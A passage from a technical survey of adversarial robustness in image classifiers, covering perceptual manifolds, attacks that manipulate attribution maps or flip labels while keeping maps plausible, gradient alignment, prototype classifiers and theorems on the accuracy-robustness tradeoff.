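Both explanations start from regularities in the data, but shared data may not be enough for attacks to transfer. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one learning method rarely fooled networks trained by another, which suggests that the networks must also learn in a similar way. Stevinson and colleagues found that vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged their classes similarly from run to run, with cats near dogs. But when they fine-tuned a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the classes in the narrow layer became random. If the arrangement of class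 directions were the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer less well between networks fine-tuned this way.

### Inputs that a network confidently accepts

Salvatore and colleagues ask which images a network would confidently call a cat. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that increases the probability of the class. They keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, and stop as soon as the probability exceeds 0.9.

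They then estimate how many dimensions these samples occupy. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and in no others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in only two directions, with nine times as much variance in one as in the other, it is about 1.2. A second measure uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

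| CIFAR-10 images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs an ordinary network confidently accepts | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same, for the most robust networks tested | about 250 | about 150 |

The full space has 3,072 dimensions. The gap is very large on either measure, though the paper's summary figure mixes the two by comparing 3,060 with 20. On ImageNet, inputs that an ordinary network classified confidently had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, gave a similar ratio for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

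Salvatore and colleagues tested their argument that such a large set must pass close to any photograph by comparing 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 71%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and the search had to move further from its starting noise to reach them. In the most robust networks, some samples from the lowest-dimensional classes were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer. None of the networks had been trained to reduce manifold dimension.

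These results are correlations, and part of the trend could come from the way the samples are made. Uniform noise already varies in all 3,072 directions. If every noise image lies close to the region that the network classifies as "cat", the search stops after a small change, and the samples keep nearly all of the noise's variety. A high participation ratio would then mostly reflect how close the region is. The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 might also by itself lower the dimension for robust networks, because it selects a more extreme set of inputs for them. Robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks.

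The comparison with people is also uneven because it compares every input that a network classifies as a cat with natural photographs only. People would still recognize a cat in a slightly noisy photograph. Noise can change an image in all 3,072 directions, so the set of images that people call cats must also extend some distance in every direction. It may still extend much less far in most of those directions than the network's set does.

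Their random-ellipsoid model supports the argument about distance, but it is only a rough guide to real networks. For an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, the full formula for the expected squared distance is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term disappears when d equals D, and the distance that remains depends on the ellipsoid's size and shape. The figure of about 50 at full dimension comes from a simulation with radii drawn at random between 6 and 30, to match the estimated volume of an ordinary network's manifold. With those radii, the formula gives only about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

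Both values exceed the squared length of about 3 that a budget of 8/255 allows. One reason is that an adversarial example only needs to get the wrong label, not to get it with 90% confidence. Real decision regions also don't have to be ellipsoids or lie at random positions relative to photographs, though Salvatore and colleagues found that starting from real photographs instead of noise gave similar, slightly shorter distances.

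### Which accounts can be true together

Non-robust features and tilted boundaries can both contribute to one network's vulnerability. The mislabelled-image experiments show that many ordinary perturbations carry information about the target class, while Nakkiran's perturbations carry no such information that another network can use. Li and Li's theorem adds to the non-robust features account by describing how training could favor a weak feature over a strong one if the weak one has more total signal in the data.

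Superposition is harder to reconcile with the claim that vulnerability comes from the data. In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, small networks trained on the same data were robust if they had enough room and vulnerable if they didn't, so whether a pattern is easy to exploit can depend on how the network stores it. Superposition is still compatible with the training experiments. The best perturbation in the three-class example increases the real evidence for the target as well as the unrelated input, so a new network could learn something true from it. Gorton and Lewis suggest this is why training on mislabelled adversarial examples works.

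The two accounts might both describe the same result. The images that Ilyas and colleagues built with a robust network may contain fewer features for a new network to store, which would reduce the need for superposition. Measuring superposition in networks trained on those images would test this. If it were no lower than in ordinary networks, the gain in robustness would have to come from which features the images contain rather than from less superposition.

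The high dimension of perceptual manifolds is compatible with all of these accounts, because anything that brings a decision boundary close to every photograph also brings the region behind it close. Salvatore and colleagues go further and claim that this high dimension is the fundamental reason for adversarial examples. To support that, someone would have to train networks to reduce the dimension directly, without adversarial training, and show that they became more robust.

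## Tests of whether a plausible explanation means a stable prediction

An attribution map scores each input value by its importance to one prediction. For a photograph, software usually draws the scores as a second image, with brighter pixels for higher scores. If a classifier answers "dog" and the bright pixels cover the dog, the prediction looks well founded. A sensible map would also be an easy test of robustness if it meant that no small change could flip the label. The training experiments of Ilyas and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because they showed that networks rely partly on patterns people can't see. Other researchers tested the connection directly by trying to change the map and the label separately.

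### How attribution methods assign scores

Let S(x) be the network's score for the class it predicts. The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, the rate at which S changes as each input value changes:

$$m_i=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the input value itself, so an input of 0 always gets a score of 0:

$$m_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

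Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to x:

$$m_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\big)\,dt.$$

The averaging matters when a score has levelled off. Suppose S equals its single input up to 1, then stays at 1. When the input is 3, the slope is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input both give 0, even though this input produced the whole score. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1, because the slope averages 1/3 along the path from 0 to 3, and 1/3 × 3 = 1. The scores that integrated gradients assigns to the inputs always add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness.

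Many other methods are closely related to these three. DeepLIFT and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation both pass importance backwards through the network layer by layer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that this amounts to computing a modified gradient.

### One bright spot and 9,999 blank inputs

A linear classifier with 10,000 input values outputs "dog" when its score is positive. One visible feature has the value 3 and a weight of 1. The other 9,999 inputs have the value 0 and weights of 0.01 or −0.01, so the score is 3. Gradient times input attributes 3 to the visible feature and 0 to every other input, as does integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline.

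By the dual-norm rule, an l-infinity budget of 0.05 can lower the classifier's score by

$$0.05\times(1+9{,}999\times0.01)=5.05,$$

which takes it from 3 to −2.05 and flips the label. About 99% of that change comes through inputs where the map is blank. The smallest budget that flips the label is about 0.03. Someone who took the map as a complete list of what mattered would expect the visible feature to have to fall by 3, about 100 times as much.

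For a linear score, the gradient-times-input map gives the exact contribution of every input. But robustness depends on what each input could contribute after a change, and the map assigns 0 to any input of 0, however large its weight is.

The perturbation hardly changes the map either:

| Gradient times input | Before | After a perturbation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible feature | 3 | 2.95 |
| Each of the other 9,999 inputs | 0 | −0.0005 |
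| Sum, which is the classifier's score | 3 | −2.05 |

The classifier has changed its answer, but a picture of the absolute values would still show one bright spot in the same place.

The plain gradient contains the missing information, because it is 1 at the visible feature and has magnitude 0.01 everywhere else. But if the largest value appears as white on a screen with 256 brightness levels, each small weight is fewer than three levels above black. A viewer can easily overlook these weights, even though their magnitudes add up to 99.99.

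### Changing the map while the label stays the same

The gradient of a linear score is the same at every input, so no perturbation can change the gradient map. With a non-linear score, the map can change even when the score does not. For example, let S be the larger of two inputs. At (1.00, 0.99), all three methods assign the whole score to the first input, and at (0.99, 1.00), they assign it all to the second. Changing each input by 0.01 moves the entire attribution from one input to the other, while the score stays at 1.00.

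In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for such perturbations in real networks. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled correctly. Their attacks took up to 300 gradient steps, each increasing a measure of how much the map had changed, and kept the image with the most changed map among those that still had their original label. One attack reduced the importance of the pixels that had originally scored highest. Another moved the map's center of mass as far as possible, and a third increased the importance of pixels in a chosen region. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the third attack shifted importance from a truck in a photograph to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

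The attacks worked on gradient maps, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, though integrated gradients was the hardest to change. Even random changes of 8/255 left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. That figure exaggerates the visible difference, because random changes mostly preserved the overall shape of the map. The attacks that moved the map's center of mass also changed its shape.

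Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training images affected it most. They tested 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers. On average, only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five after a perturbation of the same size. In one case, the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses, even though the network's confidence in the label "sunflower" rose.

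A perturbation δ changes the gradient by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues use this to analyze a linear score passed through a curve, S = q(w·x). The worst l-infinity perturbation changes every entry of the gradient by the same proportion, approximately

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1\,\frac{q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}.$$

As in the linearity account of adversarial examples, this grows with the number of inputs. But a map scaled to a fixed total doesn't change if every entry changes by the same proportion. Importance can move from one input to another only if the network has units with different weights, as in the example with the larger of two inputs.

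Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimizes

$$\|m(x')-m_{\text{target}}\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2,$$

where m is the map, f the list of network outputs and γ the importance of keeping those outputs fixed. For each of six attribution methods, they took 100 random ImageNet photographs and gave each the map of a different photograph. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until its map showed the outline of a cat. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. They did not set a budget in advance but measured afterwards how similar the images were. In another demonstration, the new map contained readable text announcing that someone had manipulated it.

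Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient points at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a long way while the output stays constant. For the gradient n scaled to length 1, they prove that

$$\|n(x)-n(x')\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x,x'),$$

where λ_max is the strongest curvature nearby and d is the distance along the surface. Networks of ReLU units have sharp kinks, where the curvature has no limit.

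They therefore propose computing the map from a smoothed copy of the network, which replaces each ReLU with a rounded curve called softplus. A larger value of the parameter β makes the curve follow the ReLU's kink more closely. For example, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives the larger of two inputs. With β = 100, the smoothed gradient assigns 73% of the importance to the first input at (1.00, 0.99) and 27% at (0.99, 1.00). With β = 1, both figures are within half a point of 50%. In the experiments, smoothing restored the original maps after an attack. Maps from smoothed copies were also much harder to manipulate when attacked directly.

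Smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged, so every adversarial example still works. A stable map can therefore come from a network with no robust accuracy. A map can also change when the prediction doesn't, as in the example with two inputs, where the score is very stable. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the maps before and after an attack can both be correct, since each describes the network's sensitivity at a different input.

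### Changing the label while the map stays the same

For someone checking predictions, the more dangerous case is a wrong label with a convincing map. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that an attacker can produce both at once. Their attack extends projected gradient descent with a second term in the loss:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)+\lambda\,\|m(x+\delta)-m_{\text{target}}\|^2.$$

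The first term makes the classifier predict the target class t, and the second keeps the map close to a chosen one, usually the map of the unaltered photograph.

They tested it on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with four explanation methods. One was the gradient. Class activation mapping adds up the activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their importance to the class. MASK searches for a small region that, when replaced with noise, sharply lowers the probability of the class. RTS is a separate network trained to produce the explanation map in a single pass.

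| Explanation method, ResNet-50 | Success at changing the label | Change in map, ordinary attack | Change in map, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Class activation mapping | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The last two columns give the average change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary attack with a budget of 0.031 changed the maps noticeably, so some researchers had hoped to detect adversarial examples from their explanations. The combined attack removed most of that change and still succeeded nearly every time. On a second network, DenseNet-169, it succeeded 96% to 100% of the time.

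Zhang and colleagues counted a map as plausible if its bright region overlapped the original map's by more than half, a standard they borrowed from object detection. The average overlap exceeded that threshold for all four methods. They then attacked a competition-winning skin cancer classifier, where the average overlap was above 0.62.

The attacker doesn't have to preserve the original map. In another experiment, the target map was a rectangle or circle at a random position, and the attack still reached the target class in at least 99% of cases. The researchers also produced images that the network assigned to one class but whose map came from a photograph of another class. The attacker could therefore choose the label and the map almost independently.

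Zhang and colleagues do prove one limit for integrated gradients. Their proof uses the original image as the baseline, but completeness gives a similar result for any fixed baseline. If m and m′ are the maps of one class's score before and after the attack, then

$$\sum_i|m'_i-m_i|\;\ge\;|S(x')-S(x)|.$$

The total change in the map has to be at least as large as the change in the score. But a probability can change by at most 1, and an ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the average change could be less than 0.00001 per value. In the linear example, the map changes by exactly as much as the score, a total of 5.05, and nearly all of that comes from changes of 0.0005 to individual values.

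Comparing several explanation methods may be a better check than studying one. When the attack preserved the MASK map, it changed the RTS map by 0.74 and the class activation map by 0.34, more than an ordinary attack did. But an attacker who expected this check could add every method to the loss. Zhang and colleagues did not test that. They did adapt their attack to a detector that compares the network's predictions before and after smoothing the image. The detector caught 99% of the images built to preserve RTS maps before the adaptation and 3.4% after it.

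All of these attacks assume full access to both the classifier and the explanation method. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) presents an attack that relies on queries to the system instead. It reports high success rates on ImageNet against several classifiers and their explanations, but the experiments used only one explanation method.

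### Why the gradient of a class score need not reflect the decision

Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Many attribution methods use the gradient of the predicted class's logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this gradient can be almost anything. Let f_i be the logits and add the same function g(x) to all of them. The probability of class i becomes

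$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The probabilities are unchanged for every possible input, but the gradient of each logit has changed from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g.

For example, if g is minus the logit for "dog", the new logit for "dog" is 0 everywhere, so its gradient map is blank. If g(x) is a·x for some picture a with very large values, the gradient map of every class looks like the picture a. All of these networks make the same predictions, so they have the same adversarial examples and robust accuracy.

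The problem disappears for differences between logits, since g cancels out of f_i − f_j. It also disappears for gradients of probabilities, which Zhang and colleagues used for their gradient map. But even these gradients can change a lot when the function hardly changes. Adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to a score never changes it by more than 0.001, but can change its slope by 1. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate a similar effect for gradients of the loss.

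Logit gradients can be arbitrary, but in ordinary networks they often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also act as a rough model of what each class looks like. If all classes are equally common, we can treat e^{f_i(x)}, suitably scaled, as the probability density of images in class i. The gradient of that logit then points in the direction that makes an image more typical of the class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training a network so that the implied density matched the real images more closely. Its gradient maps became more structured and did better on tests of explanation quality, but its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the match worse had the opposite effect on the maps.

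A clear gradient map may thus reflect what a network has learned about how dogs look rather than how it separates dogs from cats. The same objection applies to a common test of attribution maps, in which researchers delete the lowest-scoring pixels and check whether the output barely changes. If the output is a logit, the test measures how typical the altered image is under the density that the logits imply. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

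*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that if real images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images, a developer could deliberately give a network almost any gradient map without changing its predictions on real images. This is because, by a theorem in geometry, a function defined on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with freely chosen slopes at right angles to the surface.

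In the linear example, the gradient map can also change without affecting clean accuracy. If the 9,999 inputs are 0 in every real image, their weights do not affect the classifier's output on real images, and the training data cannot determine them. Changing those weights would alter both the gradient map and the classifier's adversarial examples, whereas adding g to every logit alters only the map. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries also depend on directions in which real images vary little or not at all.

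### Clearer gradients in robust networks

Some evidence connects readable explanations with robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks show the outline of the photographed object, while those of ordinary networks look mostly like noise.

The same difference appears when researchers alter an image to raise the score of another class. With an ordinary network, the result is usually a grainy version of the original image, while with an adversarially trained network it resembles the other class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, so adversarial training is not the only method that produces readable gradients.

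A linear classifier suggests one reason. Adversarial training pushes it to classify correctly even after a perturbation lowers its score by ε‖w‖₁. In the example with 10,000 inputs, this reduction is 5.05, and the small weights account for 5.00 of it. Training would therefore push these weights strongly toward zero. With them gone, the gradient would point only at the visible feature.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to measure the connection. They define the alignment between an image and its gradient map as

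$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|_2}.$$

The numerator of the alignment is the absolute value of the sum of the gradient-times-input map. For an image of fixed l2 norm, alignment is highest when the gradient is a multiple of the image. For a two-class linear classifier with score w·x, the alignment is |w·x|/‖w‖₂, which is the l2 distance from x to the decision boundary. A more robust linear classifier therefore has a gradient map that looks more like the image.

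This equality depends on measuring distance in l2 and on the score having no constant. If the score is w·x + b, the distance becomes |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂ but the alignment does not change. With a single input of 1, a weight of 1 and b = −0.9, the alignment is 1 and the distance is 0.1. In the example with 10,000 inputs, removing all the small weights raises the alignment from 2.12 to 3, while the l-infinity distance to the boundary rises from 0.03 to 3.

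Etmann and colleagues trained 16 deep classifiers on MNIST and fine-tuned several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, penalizing the gradient to make some more robust than others. They estimated each network's robustness by attacking 1,000 images. On ImageNet, networks with a higher median distance to the decision boundary also had a higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with robustness at first and then levelled off.

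Within each ImageNet network trained in the study, however, there was no visible correlation between an image's alignment with its saliency map and its distance to the decision boundary. Someone deciding whether to trust one prediction has only one map, so a relation that holds only when comparing averages across networks is of very little help.

Another quantity computed from gradients did predict the distance for individual images. It divides the predicted class's lead over each rival by the size of the gradient of that lead, and takes the smallest result:

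$$\tilde\rho(x)=\min_{j\ne k}\frac{f_k(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_k(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|_2},$$

where k is the predicted class. This is the distance to the boundary if the network were linear. It correlated strongly with the distances that a minimum-norm attack found, on both MNIST and ImageNet. The useful information was in the lead and the length of the gradient, neither of which a normalized picture shows. Gradient masking would still mislead this estimate, since both it and the attack depend on gradients.

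### Whether readable gradients make a network robust

*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) raises the converse question. For logit gradients, the argument of Srinivas and Fleuret rules out a general yes. Take any network with no robust accuracy and add

$$g(x)=\frac{c}{2}\|x\|_2^2$$

to all its logits. The gradient of g is cx, the image itself multiplied by c. If c is large, every gradient map looks like the photograph and the alignment is close to its maximum, but the network has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. Readable gradients might still accompany robustness in networks trained by ordinary methods, since training doesn't normally add such a function. That would be a fact about the training methods, and a developer who wanted readable maps could break the connection.

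*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that some models' gradients look meaningful to people because of off-manifold robustness, meaning stability against changes that lead away from the surface on which real images lie. If a score hardly responds to those changes, its gradient must point mostly along the surface, towards other realistic images. This reasoning does not require the score to be stable along the surface as well, so a network could have readable gradients and still give a different answer after a small, realistic-looking change.

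A defence from 2024 shows how readable perturbations can mislead. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan combined predictions from several layers of a network that was given noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Attacks on the defence produced perturbations that resembled the target class, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented this as evidence that the network's perception had become more like a person's. The defence also scored well against standard attacks. Later that year, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, showed that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions had masked the gradients. A stronger attack that accounted for this removed most of the defence's apparent robust accuracy.

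The attacks did find readable perturbations, but an attack returns only one perturbation from a ball that may contain many. Even if that one looks like a cat, others in the ball could look like nothing recognisable. If the defence also misdirects the search, the perturbations found are even less representative.

### Prototype classifiers

A prototype classifier stores example inputs for each class and gives a new input the label of the nearest one. The explanation of a prediction is the example that decided it. This explanation comes directly from the decision rule, whereas an attribution map is computed after the prediction.

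It can also provide a certificate. Let d⁺ be the distance from x to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving x by r changes each distance by at most r, so the order cannot reverse while r is less than

$$r(x)=\frac{d^--d^+}{2}.$$

If the distances are 3 and 5, no perturbation shorter than 1 can change the label, so the same two distances that explain the prediction also guarantee its stability up to that size.

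Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so practical systems first pass the image through a deep network and compare the outputs, called embeddings. The certificate then covers only changes in the embedding. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove a theorem that extends it to changes in the image. If the certified radius in the embedding is r(x) and the network's Lipschitz constant around x is at most L, the certified radius in the image is at least r(x)/L. For example, if r(x) = 1 and L = 2, no image perturbation with norm below 0.5 can change the label.

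To keep L small, they added Gaussian noise to each training image and penalized the network whenever the embedding moved by more than 0.032 times the length of the noise. They then compared prototype classifiers with and without this penalty. Each classifier had one prototype per class, stored as an image so that a person could look at it. Imagenette, the third dataset in the comparison, contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

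| Prototype classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no penalty | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Clean accuracy, with penalty | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| Average l2 change needed to flip the label, no penalty | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| The same, with penalty | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |

On MNIST, the classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under projected gradient descent with an l-infinity budget of 0.20, while the one without it had near-zero accuracy. Both classifiers have the same kind of readable explanation and nearly the same clean accuracy, so a reader could not have detected the difference from the explanations or the clean accuracy.

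The penalty didn't produce certificates. The theorem requires the limit to hold for every small change, but training only encourages it for random ones. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still violated it. On CIFAR-10, the average stretch was 0.081, about two and a half times the intended limit. The stretch in the worst direction could be much larger than the average, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness they report as empirical.

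Even the empirical gains are uneven. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under projected gradient descent but did not change the average l2 perturbation needed to flip a prediction, which is less than half the usual l2 budget of 0.5. The attacks were also weaker than a full AutoAttack evaluation, so the true robust accuracy could be lower. In early experiments, Khan and colleagues mistakenly included the penalty in the loss used to guide the attack. Because the penalty works against the attack, the classifiers looked much more robust than they were.

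Certified prototype classifiers exist, but they avoid the problem of an unconstrained embedding. Khan and colleagues cite 2022 work by Voráček and Hein that certified 40.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, with a clean accuracy of 80.3%. Voráček and Hein measured distance with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, so the certified figure can't be compared with certificates for an lp ball.

### Using an explanation as evidence

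An attribution map is most useful as a source of testable hypotheses. If the bright pixels for "dog" cover a patch of grass, the next step is to replace the grass and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, this is direct evidence that the classifier relies on the background, even if the attribution method is flawed. A map that highlights the dog does not show that the classifier ignores the background, because thousands of pixels that look faint on the map may still be able to change the prediction.

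An unexpected map is also a reason to look more closely at an image, because the ordinary attack left visible traces in the explanations in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. However, small harmless changes can disturb maps too, and an attacker who knows the explanation method can remove the traces. Checking maps is therefore better suited to finding accidental errors than to defending against someone who is trying to evade the check.

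To support a claim that a prediction is stable, a gradient needs two additions that a picture lacks: the size of the predicted class's lead and a limit on how fast the gradient can change nearby. Let s be the lead over a rival class and G the l2 length of the lead's gradient. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, then after any perturbation of length r the lead is at least

$$s-Gr-\tfrac12Mr^2.$$

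The rival class cannot score higher than the predicted class while this expression is positive. With s = 1 and G = 1, the certified radius is 1 if M is 0, but only 0.5 if M is 4. Repeating the calculation for every other class certifies the prediction. An ordinary ReLU network has no finite M because its gradient jumps at every kink, so its gradient at a single input cannot provide this guarantee.

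## Theorems on the conflict between accuracy and robustness

In some theorems, the conflict comes from the data, and no classifier can be both accurate and robust even if its designer knows everything about the task. In others, a classifier that is both exists but is hard to learn because there are too few training examples or parameters.

### A task where no classifier has both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class task in which unlimited data does not help. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

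$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

Here p is a probability of at least one half, not the p of an lp norm. Suppose the strong feature matches the label 70% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

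An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This shifts the center of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the same classifier is then right 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

| l-infinity budget | Robust accuracy, averaging the weak features | Robust accuracy, strong feature only |
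|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 70% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 70% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 70% |

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature, but the theorem rules out any combination that gets the best of both. Let δ be the clean error rate (in this theorem only, not a perturbation). If the budget is at least 2η, then for any classifier

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

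The proof uses one fixed attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. This gives the weak features of a +1 input exactly the distribution they would have for a −1 input, and vice versa. Let u be the probability that the classifier predicts the opposite class when the strong and weak features point to the same class, and let v be the probability that it predicts the strong feature's class when they point to different classes, each averaged over the two classes.

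On unaltered inputs, the weak features come from the true class. The classifier is wrong with probability u when the strong feature is right, and with probability v when the strong feature is wrong:

$$\delta = p\,u+(1-p)\,v.$$

Under the attack, the weak features come from the wrong class. The classifier is now right with probability v when the strong feature is right, and with probability u when it is wrong:

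$$A = p\,v+(1-p)\,u.$$

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = p\,v+\frac{p^2}{1-p}\,u\;\ge\;p\,v+(1-p)\,u = A,$$

because p is at least one half. A better attack could only reduce A further, so the bound also holds for robust accuracy.

For p = 0.7, the factor is 7/3. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 2.3% robust accuracy, and one with 90% clean accuracy has at most 23.3%. At 70% clean accuracy, the limit is also 70%, and the classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

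The theorem has the same form in the version that Tsipras and colleagues (2019) published at ICLR. In their example, p = 0.95, which makes the factor 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. They claim in the published abstract that an inherent tension exists between the two goals, but in a revised version they claim only that it may exist.

The theorem counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the original input's label, which is the corrupted-instance definition. In the example with 10,000 features, a typical attacked input is over 20 million times more likely to have come from the other class, so the averaging classifier gives the best possible answer to the input it receives. If we instead took the altered input's most likely label as the truth, the classifier would look almost perfectly robust. The theorem is relevant to photographs to the extent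 that people still see the original label after the weak patterns have changed to match the other class.

Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed which classifier training produces, using a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate the classes by a margin. When p is at most 0.975 and η is at least 4/√d, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Minimizing the robust loss instead gives the weak features zero weight, and both accuracies equal p.

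### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, on the split of robust risk into standard risk and boundary risk. They call the first part the natural error and the second, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can flip, the boundary error:

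$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The split holds for every classifier and every dataset, and both terms could be zero, so it does not prove a conflict. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example in which the terms cannot both be zero. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates in strips as wide as the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.1, there are ten strips. A classifier that follows them has no natural error, but every input is within 0.1 of the next strip, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, compared with 100% for the first classifier. The labels contain no noise. The conflict arises because the classes touch and because an input keeps its original label after a perturbation moves it into the next strip.

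For two classes and a score f whose sign is the prediction, TRADES replaces the 0-1 loss in both errors with a smoother loss φ:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

φ can be the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). If the attacker can flip the prediction, some x′ in the ball makes f(x)f(x′) zero or negative, and the hinge loss there is at least 1. The second term is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. This gives a bound on robust error, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues prove that no tighter bound holds for all distributions and classifiers. The bound may still be loose for a particular set of photographs.

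With more than two classes, they use cross-entropy and multiply the second term by 1/λ:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\tfrac1\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

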